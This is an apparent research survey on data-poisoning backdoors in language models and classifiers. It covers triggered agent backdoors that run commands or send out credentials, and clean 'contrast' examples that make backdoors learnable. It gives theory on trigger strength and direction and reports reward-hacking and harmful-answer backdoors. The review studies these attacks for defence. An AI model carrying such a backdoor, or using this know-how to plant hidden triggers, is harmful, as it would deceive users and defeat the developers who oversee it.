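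They gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, success rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 50.9%. With a rare string as the trigger, the same model's rate over 32 attempts was only 10.5%.

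All three model sizes had the same amount of clean data and the same poison budget, so something other than the data made the larger models more vulnerable. This makes it more plausible that model size helped offset dilution of the poison when Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together. The comparison is indirect because Hu and colleagues measured what remained of the backdoor after further training, while Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor during pretraining.

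Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the rare string in a 4-billion-parameter model. When the poisoned fraction of the training data fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, attack success over 32 attempts fell from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005% it was 1.4%, but these are single runs, so the small rise is probably noise. The lowest fraction was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish in every model Souly and colleagues tried. But the total amount of poisoned text was similar, at about 500,000 tokens compared with 420,000 in theirs.

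The form of the poisoned documents also mattered. At the same 0.1%, documents that described the rule in ordinary prose gave 92.7% success with the natural trigger, while sample conversations that demonstrated it gave 3.2%. Neither form had much effect on general ability. Before the later training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

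### Scales that remain untested

The largest model in the 250-document experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that frontier models are much larger, and that writing gibberish is a far simpler behaviour than stealing data. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of the text, nearly 40 times less than the smallest fraction Souly and colleagues tested. Even a weak dilution effect could matter over that range, although larger models might compensate by learning from fewer examples.

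The evidence for agents is narrower. Hu and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and kept the amount of pretraining data fixed. *SilentCall* varied both the clean and poison counts, but only for one 4-billion-parameter model, one trigger and one command. *ToxScreen* included the largest model with a stated size in these studies, at 70 billion parameters, but did not vary that model's clean data while holding the poison count fixed.

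## When clean examples make the backdoor learnable

In most of the experiments on poison counts, adding clean data weakened a backdoor slightly, left it unchanged or tied it more closely to its trigger. But Clarke and colleagues found that a model learned little or nothing from their poisoned examples until they mixed in clean ones. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief in homeopathy that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

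### Learning German from lists of numbers

In their main experiment, mentioned earlier, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, is told to speak only German and continues lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The training data omit the instruction. For the clean examples, the same model, without the instruction, continues lists for users with other names or no name.

Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on these lists and then asked it everyday questions, such as what it thought about the weather. After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, it never answered in German. After training on the same 5,000 plus 100,000 clean examples, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never when it contained another name or none. The clean examples had reduced the poisoned share of the data from 100% to less than 5%. A smaller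 model, Gemma-3-4b-it, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test.

Training on the larger dataset also took longer, about 8,200 steps instead of 400. To check whether the extra steps were responsible, the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for equally long, and the model still gave no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, at most 4% of answers were in German, and these were about as common for unfamiliar names as for Michael. The researchers ran these checks only against the largest mixture.

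Runs with a fixed total of 30,000 examples avoid the problem because they all take the same number of steps. The share of German answers rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% with 30% poison, then fell to 0% when all the examples were poisoned. So the model learned the backdoor from 9,000 poisoned examples mixed with 21,000 clean ones, but not from 30,000 poisoned examples alone. In a second set of runs, the share was only 36.7% at 30% poison and peaked at 35% poison, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

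The model can learn the backdoor without seeing any example twice. With 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean examples, a single pass took about as many steps as ten passes through the smaller mixture, and afterward 84.0% of the model's answers to Michael were in German.

### Birds, reward hacking and digits

The German experiment relies on subliminal learning, because the model that wrote the lists and the model that learned from them started from the same weights. Three other experiments don't rely on it. This table gives the rate of the target behaviour on triggered inputs.

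| Target behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned examples alone | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Speaking like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful answers | A system prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other digits as 7 | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the bird experiment's 600 poisoned examples, Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets one that appeared in Audubon's *Birds of America* in 1838 but has since gone out of use. In the 20,000 clean examples, James or Alice asks and gets a name from the same book that people still use. Earlier research had found that archaic bird names can make some models adopt a 19th-century persona on unrelated subjects. Qwen3-8B rarely did this when trained on the poisoned examples alone, but when the clean examples were added, it usually did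 if Michael was asking.

Another language model judged these answers, and it was lenient. When a human rater checked 220 of the answers it had accepted from Gemma-3-4b-it, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the rest contained archaic or historical fragments. The rates therefore probably overstate how often the models kept up the persona, but both the coherent personas and the fragments appeared only with the name Michael.

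The check on training steps was also less direct here. Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4b-it on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples for as many steps as they had used with the full mixture. The model reached only 7.7%, compared with 77.3% on the full mixture. This rules out long training on mostly clean data as the cause, but doesn't show what 600 poisoned examples alone would do after equally long training. Runs with a fixed total of 5,000 examples partly address that question. Gemma-3-4b-it showed the persona in 47.8% of answers to Michael when 8% of the data was poisoned, compared with at most 4.9% when 60% or more was poisoned.

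The experiment on harmful answers started from inoculation prompting, a safety technique for developers who have to train on flawed examples. They add a prompt that asks for the flaw, hoping that the model will show it only on request. In this experiment, the flawed examples showed reward hacking, in which an assistant exploits the way its work is scored. The trigger was the prompt paired with these examples, which asked only for a passing score. The clean examples paired an ordinary assistant prompt with the original model's own answers to similar tasks.

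Each run in this experiment used 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, 6.7% of answers to unrelated questions were harmful under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. With 194 poisoned examples and 776 clean ones, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. The effect is smaller than in the other experiments, and reporting each run at its best of five checkpoints inflates it a little; models trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same method. A developer who tested the model after training on the inoculated examples alone would still have seen little sign of the problem.

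The digit experiment shows most clearly how clean examples affect backdoor learning. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that could already classify handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. They then added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never carried it in training, and the network classified 9.8% of these images as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 with correct labels, the network classified 60.5% of the patched test images as 7, but at most 0.3% without the patch.

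All these runs took 1,500 steps, so when clean images were added, each poisoned image appeared about 8 times instead of 38. When the added images were instead the same number of ordinary 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the rate fell to 6.2%.

The patch nearly always made the network classify the digits 0 to 4 as 7, whether or not the training data included the clean images. But without the clean images, the network also classified 83.5% of *unpatched* images of 0 to 4 as 7. It had learned from the poisoned examples to label these digits as 7, and little in the training data linked that label to the patch.

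### Task or trigger?

The invented dataset of cats, dogs and birds can reproduce this ambiguity. Suppose every cat photograph has a white patch and the label "bird". The rule "cats are birds" then fits the data as well as "a patch means bird". Adding unpatched cats with the label "cat" rules out "cats are birds". These are contrast examples, which resemble the poisoned examples but lack both the trigger and the target label. They still allow the narrower rule "a patch on a cat means bird", and a similar rule for digits may be why the patch worked on only 60.5% of the other digits.

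Clarke and colleagues describe the choice between task and trigger with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features while penalising large weights. One feature represents the training task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other represents the trigger. Poisoned examples contain both features, and clean examples contain only the task feature.

Let $\theta$ be the strength of the target behaviour in the poisoned examples, and let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the parts that the model attributes to the task and to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, training minimises

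$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are $n_p$ and $n_c$. The constant $a$ sets the penalty for relying on the task, and $c$ sets the penalty for relying on the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$ because the task is a far more prominent feature than a name, so the model needs only a small change in weight to use it. The number $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.

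At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ are zero, which gives

$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}}) = (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}}$$

The behaviour therefore divides into three parts (unexplained, task and trigger), each inversely proportional to its multiplier. Solving for the trigger's share, $L = b_{\text{trig}}/\theta$, gives the formula that Clarke and colleagues report:

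$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Their example uses $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the denominator is $1 + 0.3 + 30$, so $L$ is 0.03. Relying on the task is penalized 30 times less than relying on the trigger, and the task gets nearly all the credit. Adding 100,000 clean examples with $q = 1$ raises the task's multiplier from 50 to 100,050, which lowers the denominator to about 1.31 and raises $L$ to 0.76.

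The same equations give the strength of the behaviour on three kinds of input, as a share of $\theta$:

| Input | No clean examples | 100,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training task, with the trigger | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Training task, without the trigger | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Other task, with the trigger | 0.03 | 0.76 |

The digit results follow this pattern. Images of 0 to 4 correspond to the first two rows, and patched images of the other digits to the third. A lack of contrast examples can therefore look like two different faults, because the behaviour appears everywhere on the training task but not at all on other tasks. Clarke and colleagues saw no German because they tested their language models on ordinary conversation rather than on lists of numbers.

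### Testing the explanation

If the effect depends on the trigger, removing the trigger should remove the effect. Clarke and colleagues deleted all the names from the training data in nine versions of the German experiment. The rate of German answers fell to 0% in every version, including those where it had exceeded 90% with the names.

The formula also implies that unrelated clean data, with $q = 0$, should not help the model learn the backdoor. The German rate was 0% when general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists. Replacing half of the lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. In the bird experiment, where 200 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned, Qwen3-8B's persona rate was 60.1% when the clean examples used modern names for the same birds, about 40% when they used names of other birds, and almost zero when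 they were general instructions.

For reward hacking, the choice of clean examples mattered less. Replacing the clean answers with general instructions lowered the rate of harmful answers from 15.7% to 9.7%, still above the 6.7% for poison alone. Replacing them with maths problems lowered it to 6.0%. Perhaps general instructions have more in common with the short writing and coding tasks in the poison than with lists of numbers.

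Measurements inside two versions of Qwen3-8B support the explanation more directly. An instruction to speak German shifts the model's hidden state, the vector of numbers it computes at a given layer, in a consistent direction. In the version trained only on 100,000 poisoned examples, training shifted the state in this direction by about 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, too little to change the language of the answers. In the version trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, the shift was about 600 units for Michael, and the change for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. The poisoned examples alone therefore taught the model a weak tendency towards German for every name, as the explanation predicts, though the tendency was already somewhat stronger for Michael.

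The formula does worse on the best proportion of poison. When the total size is fixed and $a$ is negligible, $L$ is largest at a poison fraction of

$$x^* = \frac{\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}$$

In the German experiment, the poisoned and clean prompts differ only in the name, so $q$ should be close to 1 and the peak should be close to 50%. The observed peaks were at 30% and 35%. A peak at 30% would require $q$ to be about 0.18, which is hard to justify for nearly identical prompts. However, the peak's position alone is a weak test because the predicted curve is flat near the top. With the illustrative constants and 30,000 examples, $L$ is 0.81 at 30% poison and 0.83 at 50%.

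The results of the single-pass runs with a million examples differ more clearly from the formula's predictions. The constants give an $L$ of 0.93 at 2% poison and 0.97 at 95%, but German answers were common in these runs between about 2% and 50% poison and rare from 95% upwards. Training was nearly unstable at high poison fractions, which may explain some of this difference.

Without clean data, $L$ cannot exceed $a/(a+c)$, about 0.03 here, however many poisoned examples there are. This limit contradicts the results for Gemma-3-4b-it. When the model was trained only on poisoned examples, its highest average rate of answering Michael in German was 26% with 50,000 examples, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000, and it never answered other names in German. Qwen3-8B also learned from 30,000 poisoned examples alone when the researchers added the name after the lists had been written. Clean examples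 are therefore necessary only for some amounts and kinds of poison.

Learning the backdoor also requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned examples, but it answered in German 18% of the time after 500 and 70% of the time after 1,500. The formula is consistent with a minimum, because $L$ cannot exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$ even with unlimited clean data. But it also implies that more clean data always helps, which was false with 500 poisoned examples. The highest rates of German answers in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean examples, but 0% and 2% with 200,000.

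Batch size, which the formula leaves out, probably explains this. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, training with batches of 16, 32 or 64 never produced German answers, and most of those batches contained no poisoned example. Training with batches of 256, which contained 1.27 poisoned examples on average, produced some German in all three runs. One poisoned example per batch can't be a general requirement, though, since the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues scattered through pretraining were spread far more thinly.

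The training algorithm also mattered. The main experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. Gemma-3-4b-it reached German rates of 88% to 98% with AdamW, but stayed at 0% at all three learning rates tried with plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every weight. In the bird experiment, Qwen3-8B learned some of the persona with plain gradient descent but didn't connect it with Michael. Its rate was 8.8% with the name and 10.1% on control prompts. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that these runs may have trained too little.

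The effect appeared with adapters of every rank from 1 to 64, so it doesn't depend on a particular adapter size. Fine-tuning all the weights worked too, but in six of nine runs the German answers later disappeared. The language-model results come from only two small models, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. The ridge model reasonably explains why contrast helps, but it can't predict how much clean data a given backdoor needs.

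### When the behaviour is already there

Adding clean data does not usually cause homeopathic learning. Clarke and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. After this training alone, 19% to 25% of its answers to a wide range of questions were harmful. Adding 30,000 general instructions with normal answers cut the rate to 3% to 6%.

They then used a prompt asking for an evil assistant as the trigger in the 1,500 poisoned examples and added the same clean data. Harmful answers made up 49% to 54% of responses with the trigger and 3% to 5% without it, so the clean data suppressed the behaviour only when the trigger was absent. A meaningless tag also worked as a trigger when there were 6,000 poisoned examples.

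General instructions were enough here, although they had failed completely in the German experiment. This is probably because the harmful behaviour had already spread to ordinary questions, so ordinary questions with normal answers contradicted it. In the German experiment, ordinary questions already had English answers, so adding more of them did not contradict the model's association of German with the number task.

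### Clean examples with the trigger

The clean examples so far all lacked the trigger. Adding the trigger to clean examples makes the backdoor harder to learn, because the trigger then no longer reliably predicts the target behaviour.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds while trying to improve inoculation prompting. They used six combinations of model and behaviour, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each combination, most training examples showed a desired behaviour and an undesired one together. For example, one model was supposed to learn to answer in French from examples that were mostly in capital letters.

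Ordinary inoculation prompting adds the same prompt to every training example, and here that prompt asked for the undesired behaviour. Dymkiewicz and colleagues instead took the 5% of examples that showed only the desired behaviour, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and gave them a variety of other prompts. In backdoor terms, the inoculation prompt is the trigger and the repeated examples are contrast examples. In all six cases, the undesired behaviour appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it. Repeating the same examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement.

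Mistakenly sorting examples of the undesired behaviour under the other prompts made the behaviour appear much more often under those prompts. Leaving clean examples under the inoculation prompt had little effect on how often the behaviour appeared under the other prompts.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, a method they call backdoor dilution. The behaviour under that prompt declined roughly in proportion, so replacing half the responses removed about half of it. The behaviour stayed rare under other prompts.

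The loss function explains why the decline should be proportional. Suppose a share $p$ of the triggered examples show the target behaviour, and the model shows it with probability $r$ when the trigger is present. The average cross-entropy on triggered examples is

$$-p \ln r - (1-p)\ln(1-r)$$

This is smallest when $r = p$. If half the triggered examples are clean, the optimal model shows the behaviour half the time. Untriggered examples don't appear in the expression, so adding more of them doesn't change the optimal response rate for a model that can recognise the trigger. In practice, adding them may still weaken the response, because the two kinds of example share weights and training steps.

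Clean examples can also make the trigger more specific if they contain something close to it. In another version of their method, Dymkiewicz and colleagues paired the undesired behaviour with the inoculation prompt plus a password, and included clean examples with the prompt alone or with a wrong password. Even the most effective wrong or altered password produced much less of the behaviour than the correct one. Clarke and colleagues note that earlier language-model backdoors used the same idea, with clean examples that contained only part of the trigger.

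Clarke and colleagues did not test names similar to Michael, so the precision of their main backdoor is unknown. In the reward-hacking experiment, a new prompt that resembled the trigger but didn't mention passing a grading script produced harmful answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the ordinary prompt. Contrast examples that differ greatly from the trigger do little to prevent such mistakes.

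### Earlier experiments reconsidered

These results seem to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data matters little, but their experiments always included contrast examples. Both findings may hold if more clean data changes little once a model has enough contrast to identify the trigger. Neither group tested this, so it is an inference from how they built their datasets.

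In the Llama datasets, each of the $n$ poisoned examples came with one contrast example, and the rest were harmless questions. If those questions have a $q$ near zero, the formula becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n} + \dfrac{c}{a+n}}$$

The total amount of data no longer appears, so the poison count alone determines the result. That is close to what they found.

The same prediction follows for their German backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo, but for a different reason. All the clean examples in that experiment were contrast examples, and at least 900 of them were used with 90 poisoned ones. If that was already plenty of contrast, the last term in the formula was close to zero, and increasing the clean data a hundredfold could hardly change $L$.

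Removing the contrast might not have made these backdoors fail. Souly and colleagues tested their models on the same kinds of request as in the poisoned examples. These tests fall under the first two rows of the table of predicted strengths, where a lack of contrast should reduce clean accuracy but leave attack success high. *SilentCall* found this pattern when benign examples were scarce, with agents sending out credentials regardless of the year.

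The Pythia checkpoints that learned to switch to German from fully poisoned batches still trained on ordinary English. Each poisoned text was in English up to the trigger, which appeared at a random position, and only the next 300 tokens were in German. A model that learned to write German everywhere would have done badly on the English part, so each poisoned text provided the contrast that separate clean examples would otherwise provide. The texts didn't include anything that merely resembled the trigger, which may be why near-trigger accuracy fell during this training.

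Lv and colleagues also trained on their substitute portraits both with and without the trigger. Their loss required the model to match the original model on portraits without the trigger, so it could not classify every face as a hen. Their argument that a network ignores whatever surrounds the trigger leaves out this part of the training.

Lv and colleagues' *BadNets* test on the portraits gave the results expected of a model that always answers "hen". The digit network behaved similarly when Clarke and colleagues left out the correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. With no clean images, it read most digits as 7, whether or not they had the patch. Lv and colleagues don't describe how their comparison treated portraits without the trigger, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

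In another of their experiments, on CIFAR-10, attack success was 90.91% with 0.5% of the substitute data poisoned, 99.71% with 1%, and about 92% with 5% or 10%. The drop above 1% probably isn't homeopathic learning. Clean examples were a large majority in every case, so there was plenty of contrast, and the ridge model predicts that more poison should have helped throughout this range. The 1% result may instead reflect better-chosen settings or a lucky run.

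## How the shape of the clean data sets the cost of a backdoor

The ridge model helps explain when a network connects a behaviour with the trigger, but it assumes how difficult the trigger is to use rather than deriving it. Several groups have calculated this difficulty for simple classifiers. In their models, it depends largely on how much the clean data vary in the direction the trigger moves an input.

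### A picture in two dimensions

Suppose every input is a point on a sheet of paper. One class is centred 3 units left of the middle and the other 3 units right of it. Both classes have a standard deviation of 1.73 horizontally and 0.71 vertically. An attacker moves some points by 3 units and labels them all "right".

A trigger that moves points up by 3 units shifts them more than four standard deviations, so the poisoned points land above nearly all the clean ones. A flexible classifier can label everything up there "right" without changing how it labels the rest of the sheet. If the trigger moves points 3 units to the left instead, the shift is only 1.7 standard deviations. Many poisoned points from the left class land among clean points labelled "left", and a classifier can't label both groups correctly.

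Low-variance directions are closely related to the flat directions that let a small weight change create a backdoor.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) simulated these two classes in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. They used 100 training points, poisoned 20% of them and tried triggers of three lengths in five directions. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs. Triggered inputs had the lowest error when the trigger moved points perpendicular to the line between the class centres. That was also the low-variance direction, so we can't tell from the simulation which property mattered.

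### How long the trigger has to be

Their theorems cover a more general case. The attacker picks each training example with probability $\rho$, adds a vector $\eta$ to the input and gives it the target label, whatever its true class. The learner estimates the probability of each label, and its risk is the average error of that estimate. If error means absolute difference, the theorem for finite training sets says that, unless the trigger is too short for its overlap with the class difference,

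$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + h}{1-\rho}, \qquad R_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + h}{\rho}$$

Here $R_{\text{mix}}$ is the model's risk on the poisoned mixture it was trained on. The number $h$ is the probability that a clean input lies further from its class centre than a quarter of the trigger's length, measured along the trigger's direction. (If the two classes have different probabilities, $h$ is the larger one.)

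In the two-dimensional example, an upward trigger of length 5 has an $h$ of 0.08. With 20% of the data poisoned, this adds 0.10 to the bound on clean inputs and 0.39 to the bound on triggered ones. For a sideways trigger of the same length, $h$ is 0.47, and the bound on triggered inputs is above 1, so it is uninformative. The bounds are loose, but they show that a small $\rho$ protects clean behaviour while weakening the guarantee for triggered inputs.

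Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the number of training examples $n$ grows, both risks fall at least as fast as a clean model's risk, up to a constant factor. For Gaussian data and a fixed poison fraction, they prove that the best trigger direction is the one in which the data has the lowest variance, and that the trigger's length must grow like $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

The logarithm comes from the thin tails of the Gaussian distribution. For a trigger of length $s$ in a direction with variance $\sigma^2$, $h$ falls roughly like $e^{-s^2/(32\sigma^2)}$. If a clean model's risk falls like $n^{-\gamma}$, then $h$ falls at least as fast when $s^2 \ge 32\gamma\sigma^2 \ln n$. This requirement gets stricter as $n$ grows, but going from a thousand examples to a million only doubles $\ln n$, so the trigger has to be just 41% longer. A trigger that doesn't meet the requirement may still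 work on nearly every input.

If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction provably succeeds. The corner pixel in the *BadNets* digit experiment, which is always dark in clean images, is an example. But the proof applies only as the amount of data grows without limit, and it assumes that the learner handles the poisoned mixture as well as it handles clean data. In experiments from the paper that contains the proof, the brightness of a corner patch still mattered. On CIFAR-10, raising the patch's pixel values from 15 to 30 out of 255 increased attack success from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%.

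### When a stronger trigger backfires

These bounds assume that the trigger is equally strong in training and testing, but an attacker may be able to use a stronger one in training. A sticker on a road sign can't be too conspicuous, while poisoned training images can carry a trigger of any strength. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the test trigger fixed and varies the training trigger.

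In the model, clean inputs with label $y = \pm 1$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The attacker takes a fraction $\phi$ of the training set, all from class −1, adds $\alpha v$ to each input and changes its label to +1. The vector $v$ has length 1, so $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger. The classifier has weights $\theta$ and outputs +1 when $\theta^T x$ is positive. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large weights.

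The results depend on the average values of two numbers. $h_\mu = \mu^T\theta$ measures how strongly the classifier responds to the difference between the classes, and $h_v = v^T\theta$ measures how strongly it responds to the trigger. Flynn and colleagues assume that the trigger direction is almost unrelated to the class difference, and that the number of input features is comparable to the number of examples. For the squared loss, they find

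$$h_v(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

with

$$A = \tau\phi\, g_{vv}\big(1 + 2\tau(1-\phi)g_{\mu\mu}\big), \quad B = 1 + \tau g_{\mu\mu}, \quad C = \tau\phi\, g_{vv}\big(1 + \tau(1-\phi)g_{\mu\mu}\big)$$

The number $\tau$ is between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when examples far outnumber features. The quantities $g_{vv} = v^T(\lambda I + \tau\Sigma)^{-1}v$ and $g_{\mu\mu} = \mu^T(\lambda I + \tau\Sigma)^{-1}\mu$ measure how easily the classifier can put weight on the directions $v$ and $\mu$, respectively.

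With $\tau = g_{\mu\mu} = g_{vv} = 1$ and a poison fraction of 5%, $A = 0.145$, $B = 2$ and $C = 0.0975$. The response to the trigger peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C} \approx 4.5$, where it is $A/(2\sqrt{BC}) \approx 0.16$. Doubling $g_{vv}$ doubles $A$ and $C$, which moves the peak to $\alpha \approx 3.2$ and raises its height to 0.23.

| Training strength $\alpha$ | Response to trigger, $g_{vv} = 1$ | Response to trigger, $g_{vv} = 2$ | Response to class difference, $g_{vv} = 1$ |
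|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.132 | 0.452 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.209 | 0.456 |
| 3.2 | 0.155 | 0.232 | 0.462 |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.469 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.135 | 0.481 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.485 |

When the trigger is weak, the poisoned examples look like mislabelled clean ones, and the classifier learns little about the trigger. When the trigger is very strong, a small weight on it is enough for the classifier to get the poisoned examples right. At $\alpha = 20$, a response of 0.071 adds 1.4 to their scores.

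The table gives responses, not attack success rates. A test input from class −1 with a trigger of strength $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ has an average score of $\alpha_{\text{test}} h_v - h_\mu$, and half of such inputs switch class when this average is zero. In the example with $g_{vv} = 1$, switching half of them takes a test trigger of strength 6.5 after training at $\alpha = 1$, 2.9 after training at $\alpha = 4.5$, and 6.9 after training at $\alpha = 20$.

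The peak disappears when the test trigger is always as strong as the training trigger. The average score of a triggered input then keeps rising, from −0.38 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.27 at 4.5 and 0.93 at 20. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that longer triggers always help.

### Why clean accuracy rises

A stronger trigger also restores most of the classifier's response to the real class difference, as the last column of the table shows. At $\alpha = 0$, the poisoned examples are clean inputs with wrong labels, and they weaken this response. A stronger trigger gives the classifier another way to fit those labels, so the response recovers, but only to 0.487, compared with 0.5 without poison.

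A larger $h_\mu$ improves accuracy here because the weights also contain random noise from the limited training data, and a stronger response stands out better against that noise. A larger $h_\mu$ wouldn't help if it came only from multiplying every weight by the same number, which leaves all the answers unchanged. Flynn and colleagues estimated the noise for a linear classifier that distinguishes airplanes from cars, trained on about 9,600 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 pixel values each. The noise accounted for about 20% of the variance in the classifier's scores. With far more images than pixel values, it would vanish, and a strong trigger's exact strength would no longer affect clean accuracy.

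### The most damaging direction

If $v$ is a principal direction of the clean data and the data has variance $s^2$ along it, then $g_{vv} = 1/(\lambda + \tau s^2)$, so $g_{vv}$ is largest where the variance is smallest. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, a variance of 0.9 gives the first trigger column of the table and a variance of 0.4 gives the second. The choice of direction matters most for weak and moderate triggers and hardly changes the response at $\alpha = 20$.

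Even where the variance is zero, $g_{vv}$ can't exceed $1/\lambda$. A very weak trigger needs a large weight, which the penalty discourages. In a classifier trained this way, a backdoor is therefore easy to plant along an unused direction, but the trigger can't be arbitrarily small.

More poison doesn't always strengthen the response to the trigger either. In the example, raising the poison fraction from 5% to 20% increases the response to a trigger of strength 2 from 0.12 to 0.30. But for a trigger of strength 20, raising the fraction from 20% to 30% slightly lowers the response. The response to the class difference always falls as the poison fraction rises.

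Flynn and colleagues prove all three results (rising clean accuracy, a peak in attack success and the most damaging direction) only for the squared loss, though they also prove the peak for other common losses. To see whether deep networks behave similarly, they trained ResNet-18 to distinguish the same airplanes and cars, with 5% of the data poisoned and a 2 × 2 pixel patch as the trigger. The trigger's strength ranged from 0 to 1.5 in training and was fixed at 0.5 in testing, where it changed each colour value in the patch by about 14% of its full range. Over 25 runs, average clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while attack success peaked and then fell. In a separate test of 20 trigger directions, attack success was highest in the directions where the images varied least.

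This supports the theory for one network and two classes, but the *Checkerboard* experiments showed that low variance alone doesn't always make a trigger easy for a deep network to learn.

### Networks that learn their own features

A linear classifier has to use its input features as they are, whereas a deep network learns new ones during training. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, examined how this affects backdoors by adding a single quadratic unit to a linear classifier:

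$$f(x) = w^T x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^T x)^2 + c$$

The weights are fit to two Gaussian classes by minimizing squared error. The attacker adds the trigger to a share $\pi$ of one class and relabels those examples as the other class, so the poison fraction is $\pi/2$. Without feature learning, $\beta$ is zero. With feature learning, $u$ points in the direction that responds most to the trigger.

Let $A$ be the trigger's strength in standard deviations of the clean data along its direction. In the linear model, training puts a weight proportional to $\pi A$ on the trigger, so the trigger changes an input's score in proportion to $\pi A^2$. In the model with feature learning, the quadratic unit's response grows as $A^2$ and training makes its coefficient $\beta$ proportional to $\pi A^2$, so the score changes in proportion to $\pi A^4$. These approximations apply when poison is rare. To keep the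 same attack success with 100 times less poison, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the linear model but only 3.2 times as strong in the model with feature learning.

One of their examples has a clean accuracy of 93%. For 50% attack success, their limiting formulas put the poisoned fraction of the class at $\pi \approx 1.4/A^2$ without feature learning and $\pi \approx 2.8/A^4$ with it. At a strength of $A = 5$, these fractions are 5.5% and 0.44%, and the exact curves also differ about tenfold. But the ratio between the two formulas is $A^2/2$, so at a strength of 2 feature learning only halves the poison needed.

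Clean accuracy barely changes in either case. To first order in $\pi$, the poison only moves the boundary between the classes, which makes the model less accurate on one class and more accurate on the other by the same amount, so average accuracy falls only in proportion to $\pi^2$. In the same example, poisoning 5% of the class lowers accuracy on that class from 93.3% to 91.8% and raises it on the other from 93.3% to 94.6%. The average falls by only 0.1 points, so it doesn't show the changes in each class, as with the *BadNets* traffic signs.

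The trigger strength needed is proportional to the standard deviation of the clean data in the trigger's direction, so low-variance directions again need the weakest triggers. This is clear from Seddik and Seddik's formula, although their text states the opposite at one point. In their experiments with the quadratic unit, they used the direction of highest variance, which they considered stealthier.

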